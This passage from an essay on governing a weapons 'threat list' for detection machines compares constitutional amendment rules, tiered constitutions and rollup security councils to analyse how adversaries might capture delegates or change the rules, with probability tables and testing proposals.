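The usual objection is that the two rules are never in force at the same time. Ross replied that this prevents a conflict between two current laws, but that the conclusion still contradicts the premise it came from. His own solution was to assume an unwritten higher rule that authorises the change and cannot itself be altered. Suber's *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* calls this an "invisible, immutable amendment clause". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart instead traced the authority of basic legal rules to their acceptance. On that view, a new amendment rule is valid because people accept it, and nobody has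 to deduce it from the old one.

Suber thinks that using an amendment rule to change itself may be contradictory, but that the law permits it anyway. He counts 47 American states that have amended the amendment clauses of their own constitutions. Forbidding the practice would make the highest amendment rule permanent, and he argues that law can tolerate a paradox but not an unchangeable rule.

Suber's historical evidence settles the practical question of whether a legal amendment rule can be used to change itself, and the paradox is even less of an obstacle for machines. A device can use its stored rule to check an update and then overwrite that rule, without deducing the new rule from the old one. But Suber's argument against permanent rules doesn't apply to machines, because it depends on courts and officials being able to stop applying a clause that claims to be permanent. A machine with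 a threshold fixed in its circuits will keep applying it even if people no longer accept it.

### Rules that survive a vote

Honest delegates may also want to change the rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) ask which voting rules would last if the people living under them could vote them out. They describe a constitution as a pair of numbers (s, S), where ordinary decisions take s votes and changing s takes S votes. The constitution is *self-stable* if, for every other threshold s′, fewer than S voters prefer s′ to s.

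Suppose two of three delegates think that any one delegate should be able to change the threat list, while the third wants the threshold to be two. All three would prefer two to three. If the same threshold applies to the list and to the rule, no threshold can last:

- At one vote, the third delegate raises it to two on her own.
- At two votes, the other two lower it to one.
- At three votes, all of them agree to lower it.

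A separate threshold for changing the rule ends the cycle. If one vote can change the list but changing that rule takes two, the third delegate cannot act alone, so the rule stays. This example assumes the delegates' preferences over rules, whereas Barbera and Jackson derive such preferences from each voter's chance of favouring change. They prove that a self-stable pair of thresholds always exists, and they call constitutions that use one rule for both purposes "dangerously simplistic".

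A self-stable rule isn't necessarily a good one, and the model assumes all voters are honest. Self-stability still helps estimate how many delegates an adversary must capture. Suppose nine delegates decide deletions by seven votes, and five honest ones want a threshold of five because warranted deletions keep failing. If five votes can change the rule, they will change it themselves. If changing it takes seven votes, the rule is self-stable, but an adversary who captured two of the other four delegates could supply the missing votes and lower the threshold for deletions to five.

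### Three ways to protect the rule

The charter can require the same number of votes to change the deletion threshold as to delete an entry, require more votes, or ban any change to the threshold. The table assumes nine delegates and a seven-vote rule for deletions, and it doesn't count help from honest delegates.

| Votes needed to change the rule | Captured delegates needed to delete an entry by either route | Captured delegates needed to block a reform of the rule |
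|---|---|---|
| Five | 5 | 5 |
| Seven | 7 | 3 |
| Eight | 7 | 2 |
| No change allowed | 7 | None |

Using the same threshold closes the two-step route and is easy to understand. Barbera and Jackson quote an example from a draft constitution for the European Union. Where decisions required unanimity, government leaders could let ministers decide by a qualified majority instead, but only if the leaders themselves agreed unanimously.

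Requiring eight votes to change the amendment rule, rather than the seven needed to delete an entry, limits how long an adversary's damage lasts. Under a seven-vote rule, an adversary who held seven delegates for one afternoon could lower the deletion threshold to one and go on deleting entries after losing six of the seven. Under an eight-vote rule, the adversary could still delete entries that afternoon, but the delegates could restore them later under the old rules. The higher threshold also means that an adversary exploiting the frustration of five honest delegates must capture three others rather than two.

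The protection must also cover the rule for additions. An adversary who wanted to keep a new weapon off the list could raise the threshold for adding an entry from five votes to nine, and one captured delegate could then block the weapon's addition.

Existing software shows how easily designers could leave the two-step route open. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, developed mainly at Microsoft, for organisations that want to run a shared service without fully trusting one another. The system's "constitution" is a program that counts members' votes and carries out the proposals that pass. By default, a strict majority can pass any proposal, including one to admit a member, approve new code or replace the constitution.

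If designers used this system for a threat list and raised only the threshold for deletions to seven of nine, five members could still replace the constitution and remove the new threshold. The framework lets designers set a different threshold for each kind of action, so they could prevent this by raising the other thresholds too. It also records signed proposals and votes where auditors can read them, so defenders could notice the constitutional change before the deletion. The design for AI chips needs the same care, since an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, as Petrie and Aarne note.

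### Tiered constitutions

National constitutions often make their amendment rules harder to change than most other provisions. Canada normally requires an amendment to be approved by the federal parliament and two thirds of the provinces, representing at least half the population, but a change to the amendment procedure needs the approval of every province. South Africa normally requires a two-thirds vote in its National Assembly. Changing the amendment rule or the country's founding values requires a three-quarters vote and the agreement of six provinces.

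Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, argue that setting different amendment thresholds for different provisions is better than setting a moderately high one for everything. A single threshold may be too high for routine corrections and still too low to stop an attack on democracy. They would make most provisions easy to amend and reserve the highest tier for whatever keeps elections competitive, such as independent courts and, in some countries, limits on presidential terms. For a threat list, a similar design would let delegates revise ordinary entries fairly easily and give the strongest protection to the voting thresholds, the way delegates get their seats, and the independence of the reviewers.

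They don't claim that tiers are reliable, only that these can slow some attacks and deter others. Tiers fail in several ways:

- Too much on the top tier: Ecuador requires a constituent assembly, a body convened to rewrite the constitution, for any restriction of a very long list of rights. Overuse of this kind makes the whole document rigid.
- Gaps in a precise list: leaders who cannot amend the guarantee of free speech can change who regulates the media, then use ordinary defamation suits against critics.
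- A dominant party: where one party controls most seats, it can reach two thirds or even more without bargaining with anyone.
- Captured judges: a tier has little effect if the court that decides which tier applies takes orders from the people proposing the change.

Colombia and Ecuador show that much depends on the judges. Colombia's constitution had no clear tiers, but its independent Constitutional Court still blocked a proposal that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, and he accepted the ruling. Ecuador's constitution had carefully defined tiers, but President Rafael Correa had much more control over the courts, and the Constitutional Court let him abolish presidential term limits by the easiest route. These cases are good evidence that a well-written tier is not enough, though two countries are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

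A precise rule can help people outside the courts resist attempts to get around it. In 2017 allies of Paraguay's president tried to remove the ban on his re-election through the ordinary amendment procedure, although the constitution expressly required a constituent assembly. The Senate approved the plan, but the lower house rejected it after mass protests and pressure from the United States and the Catholic Church. Dixon and Landau recommend combining precise rules with broad principles, since a principle can cover an attack that the drafters failed to foresee. A shield's machines could check only the precise rules, such as whether a reform has eight signatures. People would have to judge whether the reform threatened the reviewers' independence.

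### Clauses that nobody may amend

If a clause bans changes to a particular provision but does not protect itself, an adversary may be able to repeal the ban and then remove the provision. Drafters can close this gap with wording such as "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended", an example from Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. Suber argues that even these clauses can be changed, because courts typically approve the change.

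The legal scholar Richard Albert objects to permanently unamendable provisions on democratic grounds, because they deny citizens the power to revise their own constitution no matter how many agree. Dixon and Landau report that he would instead make a provision unamendable for a fixed period and then move it to a higher tier. The US Constitution did something similar when it barred amendments to certain provisions on slavery until 1808. That example also supports his objection, because the clause protected a bargain with slaveholding states.

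Albert's objection is even stronger for a threat list, whose authors cannot know what weapons or detection methods will exist in fifty years. A temporary ban would be safer than a permanent one. It could stop an adversary from rewriting the charter in the first few years, while the delegates were still learning how people might abuse it. However, it would also make early mistakes take longer to correct.

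### Hungary from 2010

Hungary is an example of one group gaining enough votes to change every rule. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament with a simple majority of the vote. Parliament could amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, without a referendum or anyone else's consent.

According to Dixon and Landau, the party first used this majority to reduce the powers of several institutions, including the Constitutional Court. It then replaced the constitution, claiming that the same two-thirds majority was enough. The new constitution further weakened the institutions that could restrain the majority and made the party harder to vote out. In a similar two-step attack on a threat list, the first step would be to disable the reviewers.

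In 2011 petitioners asked the Court to strike down an amendment that had taken away its power to review fiscal matters. The Court refused, partly because the constitution contained no unamendable clause. It said that limits on the amending power might exist, but that it generally had no authority to identify them. Dixon and Landau think a clearer text would have made the Court more willing to act, which is plausible but impossible to test.

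According to the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, one of the ruling party's critics, the party defended its changes by saying that each had a counterpart in some other democracy. If critics objected to its electoral districts, for example, it could point to severe gerrymandering in the United States. This defence has some force for each change taken separately, and the party could add that it had won an election and had the votes the constitution required. But the defence doesn't answer Scheppele's main complaint, that the changes worked together to entrench the party even if each was tolerable alone.

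Reviewers who approve changes to a threat list's amendment rule one at a time could miss their combined effect. One reform might shorten the waiting period, another might cut the number of reviewers, and a third might let delegates meet in private. Each could be reasonable on its own, but together they could let an adversary delete an entry before anyone outside noticed. Reviewers should therefore compare the whole procedure with the one in force several years earlier, as well as with last month's.

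Hungary's two-thirds rule counted seats, and the electoral system gave the winner a much larger share of seats than of votes. The protection a threat list gets from requiring seven of nine delegates' votes likewise depends on how the delegates are chosen. Hungary's case is weaker evidence about covert capture, since Fidesz won its seats in an election and acted openly.

### Leaving the text alone

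An adversary may not need to amend anything. Dixon and Landau note that even the very rigid US Constitution would not stop politicians from adding judges to the Supreme Court, narrowing its jurisdiction or cutting the judiciary's budget. In Argentina, Supreme Court judges have life tenure, but presidents have used bribes and threats to get them to resign. Venezuela's 1999 constitution gave civil society a significant role in choosing the Supreme Court, but President Hugo Chávez kept control partly by making transitional appointments.

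If one of a threat list's nine delegates retires each year, an adversary who controls the appointing office can block deletions after three years and force them after seven. Adding seats is faster. Under a two-thirds rule, an adversary with no delegates must capture six of the nine to win a vote. If it can add nine loyal delegates, the threshold rises to twelve of eighteen, and it needs only three of the original nine.

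Cutting the reviewers' budget can weaken a waiting period without shortening it. In the earlier model, a hostile change has a 0.12 chance of surviving a 21-day wait if reviewers take ten days on average to detect it. If the adversary gets the reviewers' funding cut and detection then takes sixty days on average, the chance rises to 0.70.

Ecuador shows how reinterpretation can make a change easy to adopt but very hard to reverse. The Constitutional Court allowed Correa's abolition of term limits to take the easiest amendment route, partly because it expanded the rights of voters and politicians. When his successor, Lenín Moreno, wanted to restore the limits, the Court seemed likely to rule that this would restrict those rights and so required a constituent assembly. Moreno used what Dixon and Landau call "a questionable maneuver" to schedule a referendum before the Court could rule, and voters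 restored the limits in February 2018.

An adversary can also get around a threat list by changing the software that applies it. Suppose the detection software enforces the earlier limit of a thousand copies per machine by keeping a running count. If an update resets the count every hour, a machine that makes 900 copies an hour will never reach the limit, even though the entry's text is unchanged and every signature on it is valid.

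Changes to this software that could make the shield detect less should therefore need as many approvals as a deletion. The machines could run the old and new versions on the same test data. If the new version misses something that the old one caught, the update would need seven signatures. This test would also slow the correction of false alarms.

### Who may override a bad rule?

A rule that is hard to change may turn out to be wrong, and making a clause unamendable does not settle who may set it aside. The Honduran constitution banned presidential re-election and any amendment of that ban. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a non-binding poll on replacing the constitution, and his opponents accused him of trying to get around the ban. The army removed him in a coup. Six years later, the Supreme Court lifted the ban on re-election. Dixon and Landau suggest that the clause added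 to the frustration on both sides because it offered no process for change that both could accept.

The delegates are a poor choice to override an entrenched rule, since it may be meant to restrain them. Judges know the rules better than most, but they have their own interests. In 2015, India's Supreme Court struck down an amendment that would have given the executive a far greater role in appointing judges. The decision may have protected judicial independence, but it also kept the power to choose the judges' successors in their own hands.

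Others would leave the decision to the public. Colombia's Constitutional Court says only a constituent assembly may replace the constitution's basic principles. The American legal scholar Akhil Amar argues that citizens could amend the US Constitution by something like a national referendum, though its text does not mention one. Bruce Ackerman, another American legal scholar, thinks change outside the written procedure can be legitimate after long public deliberation and sustained popular support. These arguments are less convincing for an urgent technical decision about a virus than for a rule about who holds power.

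The best body to amend a threat list's charter is probably a separate assembly that the charter names in advance. This assembly could change the charter but not the list, so capturing it would not be enough to delete an entry. The charter could also require two successive assemblies, chosen by different governments, to approve any change to it, which would make a temporary takeover less useful.

If each assembly had nine members and needed seven votes, an adversary could block a reform with probability 0.10 under the earlier illustrative assumptions. A single assembly that needed eight of nine votes would raise that probability to 0.23, and an adversary could also force a reform through it more easily. If the override were easier to capture than the ordinary procedure, it would give an adversary a new first step for the two-step attack.

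The machines would need to store the override assembly's public keys from the start, or the new charter would have no effect on them. Without an override, people could correct a bad rule only by dismantling the machines or reprogramming them by hand, which a shield's tamper protection is designed to prevent.

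## Putting the parts together

A second safeguard makes capture harder only if the adversary has to beat it separately. If an adversary gets past one step of a procedure with probability a and the next with probability b, and the steps fail independently, it gets past both with probability ab. But if a common-cause failure can defeat every step, the adversary's chance of getting past them all is at least the probability of that failure, however many steps the charter adds.

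Suppose a removal needs seven of nine votes and then seven of nine signatures. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, an adversary controls seven voters with probability 0.000003. If nine other people hold the keys and fail independently, the chance that the adversary controls seven people in both groups is about one in a hundred billion. If the voters hold the keys themselves, the chance stays at 0.000003, because seven bribed voters can also supply the seven signatures. Signing then still stops forged files but adds almost no protection against bribery.

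Alternative routes have the opposite effect, because the adversary takes the easiest. Until 2024, a council of twelve could change the software of Arbitrum One, a system that processes transactions for Ethereum. Nine members could change it at once, and seven could change it after a delay. The nine-vote route was supposed to stop bad changes made through the seven-vote route. But as Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) points out, the same twelve people voted in both. If seven agreed on a bad change, the other five were too few to stop it, so the real threshold was seven.

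Arbitrum's token-holders raised the lower threshold to nine. Hardly anyone voted against the proposal, but it needed a turnout of 175.9 million votes and got 188.7 million, so it would have failed if 7 percent fewer votes had been cast.

The easiest route may also avoid a vote on the list, for example if one engineer can reissue the guidance on an entry or five members can change the rule.

### One design, seven attacks

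The following charter combines rules from earlier examples. Nine members vote on the threat list and hold its signing keys.

- Five votes add an entry, which takes effect at once.
- Seven votes remove or narrow an entry, after a wait of 30 days.
- Each entry lapses after a year unless five members vote to renew it.
- Eight votes change the rules, and members must give them twice, 180 days apart.

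Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, the adversary controls each member with an independent probability of 0.1, a shared compromise gives it all nine keys with probability 0.01, and people take ten days on average to detect an attack. Suppose they can always stop one that they detect in time. The chance of a hostile removal is then

$$(0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000003)\,e^{-30/10} \approx 0.0005.$$

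If the charter also allowed emergency removals after seven votes and a one-day wait, the last factor would be e^(−1/10) and the chance would be about 0.009, roughly eighteen times higher. An adversary would always choose the emergency route, so the 30-day wait would give no protection.

| Attack | Members needed | Time exposed to detection | Harm if it succeeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a sound entry | 7 | 30 days | A known weapon works everywhere | 0.0005 |
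| Make a sound entry lapse | 5 | None after the vote | A known weapon works everywhere | 0.011 |
| Keep a new weapon off the list | 5 | None before the harm starts | A new weapon works everywhere | 0.011 |
| List a rival's harmless equipment | 5 | None | The shield destroys it | 0.011 |
| Keep a mistaken entry | 3, or 5 at renewal | Up to a year before renewal | Harmless work stays suppressed | 0.06 |
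| Change the rules | 8, twice | 180 days | The adversary controls every later change | Near zero |
| Block a reform of the rules | 2 | None | A bad rule stays | 0.23 |

Yearly expiry weakens the protection of a sound entry. In the table, an adversary is more than twenty times as likely to succeed in making the entry lapse as in removing it. The charter could close most of this gap by keeping an entry in force for 30 days after a failed renewal and letting members vote again. The adversary would then have to hold its five members undetected for the whole month, and its chance of success would fall to about 0.0005, the same as for a removal.

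The "near zero" for changing the rules deserves little trust. The formula gives about one in seven billion because it assumes that people keep detecting attacks at the same rate for 180 days. If one compromise in ten were impossible to detect, the chance would be about 0.001, no matter how long the charter made members wait.

### Who can press stop?

After an adversary captures seven of the nine members, only two honest ones remain, so cancelling a hostile removal during the wait cannot require a majority.

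OP Mainnet, another system built on Ethereum, had a weakness of this kind. Its founding organisation could switch off the usual checks and submit a false record of who owned what. The security council then had seven days to reverse it, which required ten of its thirteen members. According to L2BEAT's *Stages update*, the organisation could have stolen all the money by bribing four members to do nothing. Raising the threshold to thirteen would have made the theft easier, because the organisation would have needed to bribe only one member.

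A safer rule would let even a few people delay a change but leave the final decision to others. Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the rest deal with a bug. Similarly, any one member could delay a removal from the threat list once, by two weeks, while the separate assembly that can amend the charter decides whether to cancel the removal. This would work even after a thief had copied all nine keys, because the members would still have theirs. A captured member could also delay a warranted removal, but only by two weeks.

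The members would also have to replace the stolen keys. If that counted as a change to the rules, it would take 180 days, and the thief could keep submitting removals in the meantime. The charter therefore needs a faster way to replace keys, perhaps with recovery keys that other people store offline. An adversary can attack this process too, so it should be at least as hard to capture as the removal process.

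### Which conclusions survive?

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the 30-day extension after a failed renewal.

| Changed assumption | Removal after 30 days | Removal after one day | Lapse at renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Each member captured with probability 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Shared compromise has probability 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 0.002 |
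| No shared compromise | 0.00000015 | 0.000003 | 0.0009 |
| Detection takes 30 days on average | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| One compromise in ten is undetectable | 0.0014 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

Lapse at renewal is the easiest route in every row, and an emergency removal is always easier than an ordinary one. The factor of eighteen is less robust, because it depends only on how quickly people detect attacks and falls to about three when detection takes 30 days. The probabilities themselves are hardly worth quoting outside the example, since the chance of an ordinary removal varies more than 20,000-fold. A designer can use a calculation like this to decide which route to fix next, but not to establish that the procedure is safe.

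Doubling the chance of capturing each member barely affects removals, because nearly all the danger still comes from the shared compromise.

### A new virus and a mistaken entry

Suppose a hospital reports an engineered virus that no entry covers. On the same day, the owner of a vaccine factory complains that the shield has shut the factory down because an entry is too broad. The table gives illustrative times for dealing with each.

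| Step | Adding the virus | Removing the mistaken entry |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the claim | 1 day | 14 days |
| Voting and signing | 2 days | 3 days |
| Waiting period | None | 30 days |
| Sending the new list to the machines | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 4 days | 48 days |

As in the earlier example with offline keys, the signing times assume that each member signs on any given day with probability 0.6. Five signatures then arrive within two days with probability 0.99, and seven within three days with probability 0.98. At the earlier rate of doubling every three days, cases multiply by 2.5 before the shield starts looking for the virus.

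The factory owner fares worse. If three members refuse to remove the entry, honestly or not, the factory may stay shut until the entry comes up for renewal, which could take almost 13 months with the 30-day extension. Cutting the wait on removals to a week would reduce the 48 days to 25, but would make a hostile removal about ten times as likely. Reducing the harm the wait does to the owner would be better. If machines may only isolate equipment while someone is disputing the entry, the factory loses seven weeks' production but isn't destroyed.

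### L2BEAT's criteria

Blockchain systems already use combinations of this kind, and L2BEAT, a research organisation, grades them. Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet are *rollups*, which process transactions outside Ethereum and post the results to it. A proof system checks those results, and software on Ethereum holds the users' money. Anyone who can change that software can take the money, so L2BEAT examines who has the power to change it and how much warning users get.

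A few people control the rollup at Stage 0, code controls it at Stage 2, and Stage 1 lies in between. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets the main requirements, shown here beside the nine-member design.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Nine-member design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council size | At least 8 | No separate minimum | 9 |
| Approval needed | 75% of the council | Council acts only on errors that the software detects | 56% to add, 78% to remove, 89% to change the rules |
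| Time for users to leave | 7 days, or none if the council makes the change | 30 days, except for detected errors | None for additions, 30 days for removals |

Several signers from one organisation count as one. For outside members, the framework requires only that the council be "decentralized and diverse enough". Buterin is more specific and requires that outsiders be able to block a decision, which takes three members in a council of eight. The Block's *Base reaches 'stage 1' in Ethereum rollup decentralization* puts the requirement at over 26 percent, which is also three members out of eight.

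The nine-member design would not reach Stage 1, because five members can add an entry without notice. L2BEAT's standard makes sense for money, since a user can withdraw it within a week, but the delay would be dangerous for a list that has to keep up with a virus.

L2BEAT keeps changing the criteria. In April 2026, its *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum time for disputing a false result from seven days to five for some Stage 1 rollups. The seven-day minimum was meant to guard against an attack by most of the computers that run Ethereum. Applying the easiest-route principle again, L2BEAT decided this was excessive for rollups whose councils could change everything instantly anyway. It kept the seven-day minimum for Stage 2.

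L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* contains a stricter proposal, a "walkaway test" that requires a rollup's protections to hold even if its council permanently stops acting. One commenter objected that the test belongs at Stage 2, because Stage 1 is meant to rely on an honest council. The nine-member design would fail this test, because if all nine members disappeared, nobody would renew the threat list's entries and it would be empty within 13 months. This is a strong reason to have fallback rules.

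### How rollups score

Few projects do well. Bankless' *keeping l2s honest* reported in August 2025 that only 8 of 136 had reached Stage 1, and *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* (Seidl, 2026) reports that very few had reached Stage 2 by May 2026. IPTF, which publishes guidance on privacy for Ethereum, cites a 2025 study in which 86 percent of 129 projects allowed instant changes that gave users no time to leave. L2BEAT describes one project, AlienX, as "not even" Stage 0.

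Rollups do better when measured by value. L2BEAT's April 2026 update names five at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain. Based on the figures in L2BEAT's *Value Secured*, these five held about 90 percent of the $34 billion in rollups in July 2026.

Even Arbitrum One and Base leave an easy route open. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* reports that users get ten days to leave before an ordinary change, but none if nine of the twelve council members use the emergency route. Up to three council members can come from one organisation, so three organisations could in principle supply all nine votes, although the present members come from a wider range. L2BEAT reports that Base's council and a separate coordinating group must both approve a change, but users get no time to leave. The value of requiring both approvals depends on how independent the two groups are, and Base lists a former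 core contributor among the council's members.

*Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* warns that a member who passes identity checks could still be acting for somebody else.

L2BEAT has its own conflict of interest, because it took a one-year seat on Optimism's security council in August 2025 while grading OP Mainnet. In January 2025 it had ruled that OP Mainnet fell short of its revised standard, which is some evidence of independence. But it can be lenient. In 2023 it left Arbitrum One at Stage 1 on a promise to fix the seven-vote route, although the new criteria put Arbitrum One at Stage 0.

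A high stage also doesn't mean a system is secure. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework* (2025) warns that a team could easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 project, because the code in control may be full of bugs. Buterin's model, which gives each council member an independent 10 percent chance of failing, shows when handing control to code is worthwhile. By his formulas, if the proof system has less than a 7 percent chance of failing, a six-of-eight council that can overrule it is safer than a four-of-seven council in full control. Removing the council's power altogether is safer still only if that chance is below about one in 41,000.

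Buterin warns that council members can fail together, which favours relying on code. Adding the 0.01 chance of shared compromise to his model supports this, since code alone then becomes the safest choice once the code's chance of failure is below about 1 percent. A threat list can't rely on code alone, because although a program can check a rollup's calculations, no program can prove that a virus is dangerous enough to list. People will always have to decide that.

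### Testing a procedure

Outsiders need records to check whether a procedure works as written. A public log should contain every proposal, vote, signature and version of the list, and machines should reject any version not in the log. If some entries must stay secret, the log can include their hashes and the votes on them.

Records also reveal safeguards that have quietly weakened. Arbitrum One's period for disputing false results was supposed to last seven days but lasted six days and eight hours, though nobody had voted to shorten it. According to L2BEAT, the software assumed that Ethereum added a block of transactions every 13 seconds, and Ethereum had since sped up to one every 12.

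Other faults appear only when people try to use a safeguard. At Starknet, another rollup, three of twelve council members could in theory take over if the operator stopped or began refusing transactions. L2BEAT doubted that they could get the necessary equipment running in time, and noted that nobody had specified how users should contact them. A rehearsal would have exposed both problems. Optimism requires rehearsals, and its *Security Council Communication Thread* (2025) records that incoming members completed three before joining.

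Members could rehearse revising the threat list by adding a harmless marker chemical to it, checking that machines everywhere detect the chemical, and then removing it from the list. Some rehearsals should come without warning, on a holiday or with three members unreachable. Rehearsals should also cover replacing stolen keys, which members might otherwise attempt for the first time during an attack. Very frequent rehearsals could make members careless, though.

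Planted bad proposals test whether members read what they sign. An independent team could submit a deletion disguised as a correction, or show members one change on screen while giving them another to sign, and record who notices and when. Twelve such tests a year would give only a rough estimate of how often bad proposals get through. Even if members caught all twelve, the true rate could be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Members would have to catch all of 299 planted proposals to show that the rate was below 1 percent.

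The tests are more useful for measuring detection time. If people took an average of ten days to detect each of twelve planted proposals, the true mean would probably lie between 6 and 19 days, assuming the constant detection rate used earlier. In the nine-member design, that would put the chance of a hostile removal between about 0.00007 and 0.002. This range is wide, but it is based on measured detection times instead of guessed ones.

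An adversary could exploit the tests by telling a suspicious member that a real attack is only a drill. To prevent this, the testing team could publish a hash of each planted proposal in advance and reveal the proposal before its waiting period ends. Machines should also refuse to load anything that matches a published hash, in case a planted proposal passes and the team fails to withdraw it.

Planted proposals catch careless members but not bribed ones, who can reject every test proposal and still approve the one change they were paid to approve. Testing for bribery would require fake bribe offers, like those the *Sunday Times* reporters made to whaling officials. Members would have to agree to this when they joined. A member who reported every offer would also report the real ones.
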